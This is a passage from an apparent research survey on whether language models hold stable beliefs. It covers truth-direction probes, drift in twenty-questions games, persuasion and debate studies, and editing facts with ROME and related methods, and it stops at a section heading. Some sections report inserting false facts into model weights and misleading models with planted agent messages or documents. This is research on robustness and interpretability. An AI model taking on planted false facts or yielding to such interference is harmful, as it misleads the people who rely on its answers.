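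Merging two of Strawson's cards doesn't remove a conflict between them. If one reads "born in Graz" and the other "born in Linz", the new card has both, and the kind of contradiction that Pierre couldn't see is now easy to see. A careful person would notice it and look up the right answer. A network has no step guaranteed to compare the two entries, so it could end up like the invented model in which one neuron adds both towns and the wording of the question selects between them.

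Goodman notes that philosophers still disagree about how literally to take the comparison with files, and Goodsell concludes that it is unhelpful. Two names either share a file or they don't, but a model may share some facts between two names and not others. Goodsell proposes instead that two pieces of information belong together if the thinker can reason as though they concern the same thing, without an extra premise that they do. Researchers can test this for one pair of facts at a time.

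### Fragmented belief

A person can also hold contradictory beliefs while knowing that they concern the same thing. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but Lewis explained that his beliefs had broken into fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the street's direction, another contained the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel, so no fragment contained all three beliefs. Once he noticed the contradiction, he concluded that both ran from northeast to southwest.

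There is good reason to apply this idea to language models, because what a model retrieves depends heavily on cues in the prompt, and training doesn't require it to compare facts it learned from unrelated texts. A model might state a false inverse-cube law of gravity and still use the true law to calculate an orbit. Beckmann and Butlin describe a mechanism that could have this effect. They argue that a trained model contains many paths of inference, some of which may contradict one another, and that activation directions corresponding to particular personas determine which paths are available.

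The main worry is that if a new fragment can be invented for every surprising answer, the theory would fit any behaviour and so predict nothing in particular. Lewis's fragments also belonged to a person who could bring them together and resolve the contradictions between them. A model may identify a contradiction when both claims appear in one conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next conversation starts with the same fragments. A surprising answer may also come from a failure of recall or a strong association between words, rather than from a second belief.

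Checking the consequences of each answer would address the worry about invented fragments. Graz is in the Austrian state of Styria, and Linz is in Upper Austria. Suppose that when questions about Ilse use the word "born", a model answers Graz, Styria and a childhood in the south of the country, and when they use "birthplace", it answers Linz, Upper Austria and a childhood by the Danube. Each group of answers is coherent and can be used to predict further ones, so it is reasonable to describe them as two fragments. If the model answers "Linz" to "birthplace" but gives answers consistent with Styria to every related question, it more likely has one belief about where Ilse was born and a faulty association between "birthplace" and "Linz".

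### Who holds the belief

The definition also requires a single believer, and it isn't obvious what counts as one. A company may run the same trained model on many machines, in thousands of conversations at once, and the model may behave quite differently in each conversation. The main proposals differ on when two conflicting answers belong to one believer.

| Proposed believer | What it is | When the believer changes |
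|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The architecture and weights | Never, as long as the weights stay the same |
| Virtual instance | The model running in one conversation | With a new conversation or a different model |
| Thread | A conversation, whichever models take part in it | With a new conversation |
| Instance-persona | One persona within one conversation | With a new conversation, model or persona |
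| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, wherever it appears | With a different model or persona |

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the believer is the thread. He speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which explain behaviour as beliefs do, and leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the trained model as the believer because it is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour is too varied to fit one character. They add that Goldstein and Lederman also find the model as a whole too inconsistent for anyone to predict its behaviour from beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Lederman instead attribute beliefs and desires to individual instances, which they expect to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue whatever goals the prompt adds.

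Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Within a conversation, attention lets a model use stored activations from earlier tokens, including states that resemble beliefs and intentions. A different model that takes over can't use these activations and has to build its own from the transcript. In one of their examples, a model has begun a line of verse with "His hunger" and already plans to end it with "rabbit". A model that took over at this point would see the two words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". If the two models also disagreed about Ilse's birthplace, this would count as a contradiction within the thread, but as a disagreement between two virtual instances.

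Beckmann and Butlin consider the two persona views serious rivals. Long conversations can push a model from its usual assistant persona towards one that claims to be conscious, which they call Aura, following Chalmers. On the instance-persona view, "I am not conscious" at the start and "I am conscious" at the end come from different believers. In a small experiment with Qwen3-32B, they altered the activations stored for the model's earlier replies in such a conversation, then asked the model who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials with the original activations and a language model in all ten with the altered ones. The persona therefore persists at least partly through activations inside the conversation.

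On the model-persona view, one believer can be in many conversations at once, so it can easily hold contradictory beliefs. If one user convinces Aura that an event happened and another convinces it that it didn't, a single mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin don't consider this a decisive objection. They compare the conversations to branches from a common starting point, and think it no stranger for branches to disagree than for a person to believe different things at different times. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects lasting believers altogether. As Keeling and Street (2026) explain, he argues that several models may help simulate one character in a conversation, so no single mind corresponds to that character.

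Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning it wrote beforehand. They had two models reason about a case five times without stating a probability, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A model's beliefs about uncertain matters therefore come partly from its training and partly from what it has written in the current conversation.

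For facts learned in training, what we count as the believer affects how we describe a conflict more than how we find it. If a model answers "Graz" in one new conversation and "Linz" in another, and no user has supplied any information, the difference must come from the questions, chance or the weights. Someone who attributes beliefs to conversations can say that the model produces believers who disagree. On most of these views, asking both questions in one conversation would ensure a single believer, but the model could then make its second answer match its first. Researchers can avoid this by starting several copies from the same point in a conversation and asking each copy one of the questions.

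### Telling inconsistencies apart

| Kind of inconsistency | Evidence that would establish it | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory belief about a recognised entity | Confident, incompatible answers about one time and situation, each of which also guides related answers | The answers concern different dates, or one concerns a fiction |
| Conflict between unconnected names | Confident, incompatible answers under two names, and failure to combine facts learned under each | The model knows only one of the names and guesses under the other |
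| Fragmented belief | Each type of cue produces its own coherent group of answers, including on new questions | One phrase has a faulty association |
| Uncertainty | Answers vary as much within one wording as between wordings | Pooled answers hide a confident reply to each wording |
| Failure of retrieval | The model gives the right fact after a hint that doesn't contain it | The hint makes the answer easy to guess |
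| Change of belief | Related answers also change after new evidence | The model gives in to the user but keeps its other answers |
| Role play | Answers change with the role, while internal signs of truth stay the same | The probe works only for the model's usual persona |
| Disagreement between believers | Answers follow from what each conversation has supplied | The conversations differ only in how they word the question |

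## Beliefs tested across wordings, games and conversations

Researchers can look for a model's beliefs in its activations or infer them from its answers. The first approach usually relies on a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. To find one, researchers give a model labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and record the activations at the last token. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Another fits a linear probe:

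p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here *h* is the activation vector, μ is its average over the training statements, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *w* is the truth direction.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues searched without labels for a truth direction that gave consistent answers to yes/no questions. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions carry over between topics and sentence structures. Negation was the main difficulty. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements, and in 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent truth along two directions, one of which reverses in negated sentences.

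### Models without a consistent truth direction

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that some models were at fault rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, and counted anything above chance (0.5) as a success.

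In Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the 70B version trained further to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues conclude that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction. As a control, they gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights. The probes then scored at most 0.58 on statements about animals, down from 1.0 with the trained weights, so a probe can't separate true from false statements by itself.

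The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But when the probes from layers 4 to 10 were applied to negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers onwards ranked the negated statements correctly.

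A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the activations contain aτ along one direction and bτs along another at right angles to it. Someone who trains a probe only on affirmative statements, where *s* is always 1, gets the direction (a, b). The score it gives to any statement is then

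a · aτ + b · bτs = τ(a² + s·b²)

For a negated statement this is τ(a² − b²), which has the right sign only if *a* is larger than *b*. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, the general part explained about 0.1 of the truth-related variation and the part that reverses explained about 0.38. With these values for a² and b², the score of a negated statement is −0.28τ, which has the wrong sign. At layer 12, each part explained about 0.33, so the score would be zero. In later layers the general part was larger.

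The part that reverses would be high for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It may therefore indicate that the city and country belong together, before the model accounts for the word "not". That would fit the evidence that models recall a subject's attributes in early layers.

Bao and colleagues took activations from layer 12 or 13 in all but the two largest models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two parts are equally strong at around this depth, so a probe a few layers deeper might have passed more of their tests. Poulis and colleagues did not test Llama 2, so it is unclear whether its failures have the same cause.

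Truth directions also depend on what the model is doing with a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts about cities, the resulting directions were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Probes also transferred poorly to harder statements. One trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A single probe could therefore make a model appear to believe that Munich is in Germany but reject a statement that follows from it, when the apparent contradiction comes from the probe's failure on a statement that requires counting.

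### A truth direction that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, supplied each of the two answers in turn, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". From general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, they derived a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers. If φ is an answer's score along that direction, then

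margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

If a probe scores the factual answer to a question 3 and the other answer −2, the margin is 5. If those scores change to −1 and 4, the margin falls to −5 and the probe labels the wrong answer as factual.

A short exchange was enough to cause such a reversal. The user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the exchange then included two example questions with wrong answers. The researchers repeated the training with opposite-day versions of the general questions included, to get a direction that marks the facts whether the model is giving real or opposite answers.

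They applied this more robust direction to two scripted conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The next table shows how often the model itself answered correctly.

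| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | | 0% |

The reversed margins have at least three possible explanations. The model may have changed its belief, it may be playing a role, or it may still represent the same facts but encode them differently.

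The margin for general facts did not reverse, so the encoding did not change for every topic. The model's answers also changed, so the change did not affect only the probe. But the encoding could have changed for one topic. On opposite day, the model got 88% of the general questions wrong, yet the researchers could still find a direction that marked the right answers. A similar direction might exist in the chakra conversation. To find it, researchers would have to train a probe on several such conversations and test it on others.

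Lampinen and colleagues favour role play as an explanation. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung with the side the model was on. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its own replies, the margin recovered substantially but remained below zero. Science-fiction stories on similar subjects had much less effect than conversations. The results differed little whether Gemma had taken part in the consciousness conversation or the researchers had inserted a ready-made one.

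These results make a lasting change of belief unlikely, since a believer wouldn't normally reverse its view with every turn. They don't show that the model kept its original belief in the meantime. Someone who attributes beliefs to personas could also say that a different persona believes each side of the argument.

The evidence comes from one main model and a handful of conversations. The 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, while the 4-billion-weight version hardly changed. The activations come from the answer itself, so the direction can't have caused that answer. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues altered activations just before the answer. One change made the model more likely to say "Yes" to questions about chakras in a fresh conversation, but more likely to say "No" after the long one. Questions about consciousness showed no such reversal. A probe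 that works on short prompts may therefore give misleading results in a long conversation.

### Twenty questions

Twenty questions tests whether a model can hold on to a choice that appears nowhere in the text, whereas the conversations about chakras supplied plenty of text that could influence the model. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave models a numbered list of ten numbers or ten entities and told them to choose one secretly. A second model then tried to identify it by asking yes/no questions.

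After every answer, the researchers asked for the list number of the chosen item in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't affect later turns of the game. The drift rate is the number of times the reported choice changed, divided by the number of turns. Another language model checked whether the answers in the game contradicted one another.

| Model | Numbers: drift rate | Numbers: games with contradictions | Entities: drift rate | Entities: games with contradictions |
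|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 42.9% | 11.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5% | 81.0% | 37.7% | 41.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12.3% | 2.9% |

All four models changed their reported choice at least once in every game about entities. The researchers had turned off randomness in the models' replies, so it can't explain these changes. Letting the models reason before answering had no consistent effect. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it lowered the drift rate to 71.2% for numbers but raised it to 33.4% for entities. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

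The drift rate treats a narrow change of preference like a complete one. If a model's probabilities for a panda and a polar bear go from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55%, its reported choice changes. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured how far the probabilities *P* over the ten items moved from one turn to the next:

D = Σ Pₜ log(Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁)

In the panda example, D is only 0.02. For entities, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest drift rate of the four models but an average D of 0.09, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. Many of DeepSeek-V3.1's changes were probably between items that were almost tied.

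The models may not have chosen anything before they were asked to report it. A person can play this game without picking an animal, by keeping their answers consistent with at least one item on the list and naming one that fits when asked. GPT-4o's results match this strategy, since it never contradicted itself in the game but the item it reported changed in every game. It may have made a new choice each time it was asked for the list number, in which case no earlier belief drifted. To test this, researchers could patch the activations at the end of the instructions from a game in which the model reports a panda into one in which it reports a polar bear, then check whether its later answers change to fit a panda.

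A training experiment by Luo and colleagues also suggests that a model's reported choice is separate from its answers in the game. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on the number game to keep its probabilities close to those it gave when first asked. The reported choice became steadier, with the drift rate falling from 36.8% to 14.0%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. However, models could stay with the chosen item when it was part of the text.

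### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the prompt contains all the information about a case, such as a patient's age and medical history. A single hidden number *z*, the model's degree of belief, has to account for its answers to 16 prompts. Three prompts ask how likely something is, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease.

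Twelve of the decisions come in matched sets of three. In one, the model should act if the probability is at least 1/(r + 1). In another, missing a real case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model can take a bet that wins *r* points or loses one. Someone who cares only about the average result should use the same probability threshold in all three. The thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5% for *r* values of 2, 4, 9 and 19.

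To test whether one number is enough, Smolin and Wilder first estimated how each kind of answer depends on *z*. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. Suppose that *z* can only be 0.2 or 0.8, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that the model says "yes" to each question with probability *z*. After two "yes" answers, the probability that *z* is 0.8 is

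0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

and the probability of "yes" to a third question is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76.

For the strongest models, these predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, and *z* accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. These models nearly followed a rule of acting whenever *z* passed a fixed threshold. In less capable models, a higher *z* still made "yes" more likely, but the relationship was weak and noisy. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions for any model.

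For the strongest models, the formula also worked on an area and a type of decision that the researchers left out when fitting it. The answer to a single question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. That answer was a much poorer guide for weaker models, so asking one of them how likely something is may not help much in predicting what it will do.

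This is strong evidence that the model's answers are consistent, but one hidden number in a formula needn't correspond to one state inside the model. Two separate mechanisms that both respond to a patient's age and diabetes would produce answers that rise and fall together. The experiment also doesn't test recall of facts about named entities, and each case's description is identical in all 16 prompts.

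### How well other beliefs support a fact

Two beliefs can be equally strong and still differ in how easily something upsets them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* measures this from activations, using a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. The statements it labels true count as the model's beliefs. Those it labels true or neither are the ones the model doesn't reject. For a belief *P*,

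stability(P) = share of other non-rejected statements *x* for which Pr(P given x) > t

The threshold *t* is the lowest probability among the model's beliefs. The researchers estimate Pr(P given x) by applying a second probe to the sentence "Given x, P".

Suppose a model gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.9 each, the threshold is 0.5, and the model doesn't reject three other statements, including "Oslo is in Sweden". Four other statements can then come before each of the two beliefs. The belief about Paris stays above 0.5 after any of them, so its stability is 1. The belief about Oslo falls to 0.3 after "Oslo is in Sweden" but stays above 0.5 after the other three, so its stability is 0.75.

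In tests of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, a belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, since the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile in different models. Stability had no consistent relationship with the number of weights or layers.

The link with behaviour is weaker than the 83.3% reported earlier suggests. Only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero in the expected direction. The measure also shares the problems of truth probes. If the probe is less reliable on the longer sentence "Given x, P", some of the apparent instability will come from the wording.

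Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, measured support from answers instead. For each of 2,000 facts that don't change over time, they collected about eight neighbour facts, such as things that follow from it or other facts about the same person. They asked each question many times. If *f* is the share of correct answers to the main question and fᵢ the share for neighbour *i* of *m*, the score is

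f · (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always gives Graz as Ilse Varga's birthplace and answers three neighbouring questions correctly 90%, 90% and 80% of the time. Its score is about 0.87. If those rates were 100%, 80% and 10%, their average would be 63%, but the score would be only 0.43, because it is based on multiplying the rates, so one low rate reduces it sharply.

Xu and colleagues then tried to mislead four models about facts they had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. The prompt either showed other AI agents giving a wrong answer or discussing a similar entity, or contained a misleading document. In a pilot with 995 such facts, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The effects were much smaller in the main tests, which used one piece of interference at a time. The next table covers interference from another agent and compares the 35% of facts with the highest neighbour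 scores to the 35% with the lowest.

| Model | Fall in accuracy, high neighbour score | Fall in accuracy, low neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The neighbour score shows a difference between the two groups that repeating a question 30 times would not have shown. This supports the idea that a fact is more secure when the model knows other things that fit with it. However, well-known people usually have well-known neighbour facts, so familiarity may explain some of the difference.

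Qwen3-30B recovered many of its lost answers when asked to reconsider its reply, which shrank the fall for facts with low neighbour scores from 28.8% to 16.0%. In those cases the model had probably gone along with the other agent without losing the fact. Having a model reason step by step before its first answer was less reliable and sometimes made the fall larger. For Qwen2.5-32B, the fall for low-scoring facts rose from 25.7% to 31.6%.

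### Coherent answers and large shifts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether models' opinions change after a conversation. They asked models about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raise safety concerns, had each model discuss the question with another model for ten rounds, and then asked the original question again. In a debate, each model defended one side, while in the persuasion test only one tried to change the other's mind. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. The table shows how often the position changed, with persuasion figures for attempts to persuade with information.

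| Model | Stated view, debate | Action, debate | Stated view, persuasion | Action, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Some answers would change without any discussion. If a model chooses one side of a dilemma with probability *p*, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. GPT-5's 54.7% rate of change after a debate is not far above that limit, so the figure alone doesn't show how many of the changes came from the arguments. Its 72.7% rate after persuasion is too high for chance alone to explain. Reading alone had less effect. GPT-5 changed its stated view on 13.5% of political questions after reading long texts with a political slant, and Grok 4 changed its view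 on 27.2%.

The subject of the questions may partly explain why Geng and colleagues found these shifts while Smolin and Wilder found coherent answers. Smolin and Wilder asked about kidney disease, which a patient either has or doesn't, and gave the model evidence about it in the prompt. Geng and colleagues used moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answer, and safety requests on which models disagreed, so a model could easily give either answer to many of their questions. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar contrast within a single conversation, when Gemma still answered 95% of general questions correctly but none of those about chakras. But the subject can't explain everything, because Xu and colleagues moved models away from plain facts with a single misleading message.

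Smolin and Wilder compare answers to different prompts about one case, with no argument in between, while Geng and colleagues compare answers before and after a conversation. A model's answers can be coherent at both times even if its belief changes. Suppose that *z* is 0.8 before a debate and 0.3 after it, and that for some decision logit Pr(yes) = 2 · logit(z). The probability of "yes" then falls from 94% to 16%. If the other answers depend on the same *z*, they will shift together, and *z* will describe the model's answers equally well before and after the debate.

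Smolin and Wilder found signs of this on a small scale. They had two models reason in writing about a case, then predicted some of the models' answers from others. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when all the answers came after the same piece of reasoning. Answers that came after different reasoning about the same case still predicted one another to some extent.

The evidence is less clear on whether a long debate moves all of a model's answers together. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often than its stated views, while GPT-5 did the opposite. Different thresholds could explain part of this, since a moderate change in *z* may be enough to change an action but not a stated opinion. In both models, stated views changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

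Asking a model all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's questions before and after a debate would show whether the debate changed its belief or only what it says. If one value of *z* fits the answers before the debate and another fits those after it, the belief has changed. If the model's stated probability changes but its decisions and bets still fit the old value, only what it says has changed.

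## Prince's sibling: editing one fact about an entity

A knowledge edit changes a model's weights, so it can affect every later conversation, while a debate can change what the model says only for the rest of one conversation. If the model has something like a single database record for the singer Prince, and an edit adds a brother under "Prince", the model should also name that brother when asked about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of "the founder of Paisley Park Records" (Prince's label).

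The outcome also depends on the editing method. An edit might miss part of the model's information about Prince, or add something that overrides it, so interpreting the result requires knowing what the edit does inside the network.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

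1. In the clean run, record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model can hardly tell which landmark the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, add the same noise but put back the clean activations at one token and layer.

The effect of the restored activations is

effect = P("Seattle" in the restored run) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run)

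In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

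### The ROME edit

To test this, they built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix in one feed-forward block. The neurons' activations form a vector *k*, the key. The columns of the matrix *W* are the neurons' output vectors, so the block's output is *Wk*, the value for that key. To give Prince a brother, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the key *k*\* for "Prince" by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of the name, with 50 random pieces of text in front of it.
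2. Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model name the new brother when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Prince is a".
3. Replace *W* with a new matrix Ŵ that returns *v*\* for *k*\* and otherwise changes as little as possible.

With existing keys as the columns of *K* and their values as the columns of *V*, step 3 solves

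minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by *k*\* gives *v*\*, as required. Multiplying it by the key *k* of another name shows how much of the edit reaches that name:

Ŵk − Wk = ρ (v\* − Wk\*), where ρ = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Suppose keys have only two numbers and *C* is the identity matrix. If the key is (1, 0) for "Prince", (0.8, 0.6) for "Prince Roger Nelson" and (0.1, 0.9) for another singer, an edit to "Prince" applies 80% of the change to his full name and 10% to the other singer. Whether the edit extends to another name therefore depends on how much the two keys overlap at the edited layer.

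The key comes from the name alone, so the new value also affects questions about Prince's mother or birthplace. Step 2 protects these facts only indirectly, through the completions of "Prince is a".

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts they compiled. In GPT-2 XL, the new fact became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true fact remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. The paraphrases always kept the subject's name, however, so they don't test whether the edit still holds when the subject is called by another name.

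### What later editors changed

MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers and can insert up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that leave a chosen set of existing keys unaffected. GRACE stores new internal states in a separate codebook and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to identify which related facts should also change.

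The newest editing methods often take a whole passage as input instead of one fact. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model edited this way can often recite the passage but fail to answer questions about the facts in it. The paper attributes this failure to the training objective. Facts late in a passage are easy to predict from the text before them, so they seem to need little learning.

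### Six questions about Prince

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, which tests the consequences of an edit. Its running example gives Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, in addition to his real sister, Tyka Nelson. The table shows one question of each type, with their average score for that type after edits to facts about well-known entities in LLaMA 7B. For the last column, they left the weights alone and put the new fact in a prompt beginning "Imagine that".

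| Question | Expected answer | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Nicholas Carminowe | 100% | 100% |
| Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Nicholas Carminowe | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Professions of Prince's siblings | Nicholas's profession | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Siblings of Nicholas Carminowe | Prince | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| A sibling of Prince other than Nicholas | Tyka Nelson | 100% | 100% |
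| Prince's mother | Same as before | 20.6% | 78.0% |

ROME edits always carried over to other names for the subject, but rarely to descriptions such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". Cohen and colleagues scored only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the last row means that the edits also made it lose about four-fifths of the unrelated facts about the subject. Other correct answers, such as Tyka Nelson, survived in this set, but after edits to randomly chosen entities they survived only 17.8% of the time.

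The perfect score for other names is less impressive than it looks, because the filter removes names under which the model didn't know the old fact, and those are the names it is most likely to have failed to connect to Prince. *PropMEND* (2025) also points out that the expected answer is always the newly inserted one, so a model that repeats "Nicholas Carminowe" whenever it sees a name for Prince would pass. But the new name is also the expected answer to the questions about the founder, which the model usually failed, so it wasn't repeating the name indiscriminately.

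### Newer results

The next table compares ROME's original scores in GPT-2 XL with results from two newer studies that also edited facts about well-known entities from RippleEdits. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) used 120 edits, and *SUIT* (2025) used 100.

| Source and model | Method | Other names | Descriptions such as "the founder of" | Unrelated facts about the subject |
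|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100% | 21.8% | 18.5% |
| Cao and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | ROME | 53% | 0% | 27% |
| Cao and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | ROME | 73% | 4% | 53% |
| Cao and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 79% | 3% | 41% |
| *SUIT* | MEMIT | 13.1% | 0% | 22.0% |
| *SUIT* | AlphaEdit | 100% | 0% | 59.7% |

ROME edits to GPT-2 XL scored 100% in one study and 53% in another on questions that used other names for the edited entity. Failed edits can't explain the difference, because 96% of Cao and colleagues' edits succeeded under the original name. The choice of questions may explain it, particularly if the newer set includes names the model never learned well. Comparing conditions can be misleading even within one study. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores only the edits that succeeded, and their number ranged from 18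 to 99 out of 100 depending on the condition.

Other recent work has improved the scores without closing the gaps. *MetaKE* (2026) did better than AlphaEdit on five of the six kinds of question in Llama 3 8B, but only equalled it on questions that use another name for the entity. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made 839 edits in sequence and edited related facts along with each one. In Llama 3 8B, the score for other names was 58.2% with ROME and 73.3% with the paper's own method. Across five existing methods in GPT-J, the edits changed an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also corrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Supplying the new fact as text still works better than changing the weights. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing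 Benchmarks* (2026), a system that retrieves the new fact and adds it to the prompt scored 0.44 overall on Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME.

The edit probably fails on questions about the founder of Paisley Park Records because of where it was made. Cao and colleagues applied ROME at layer 5 of Llama 2 7B, where the edit takes effect when the model processes the name "Prince". The question doesn't contain that name, so the model has to infer that the founder is Prince. Biran and colleagues' experiments on two-step questions suggest that this often happens several layers later, after the information has passed the edited layer. Methods that alter activations in later layers do better on these questions. Cao and colleagues' method, which does this from layer 13 onwards in the same model, scored 25%, although it relies on a separate detector to decide which prompts the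 edit applies to.

### Edits in reverse, repeated edits and leftovers

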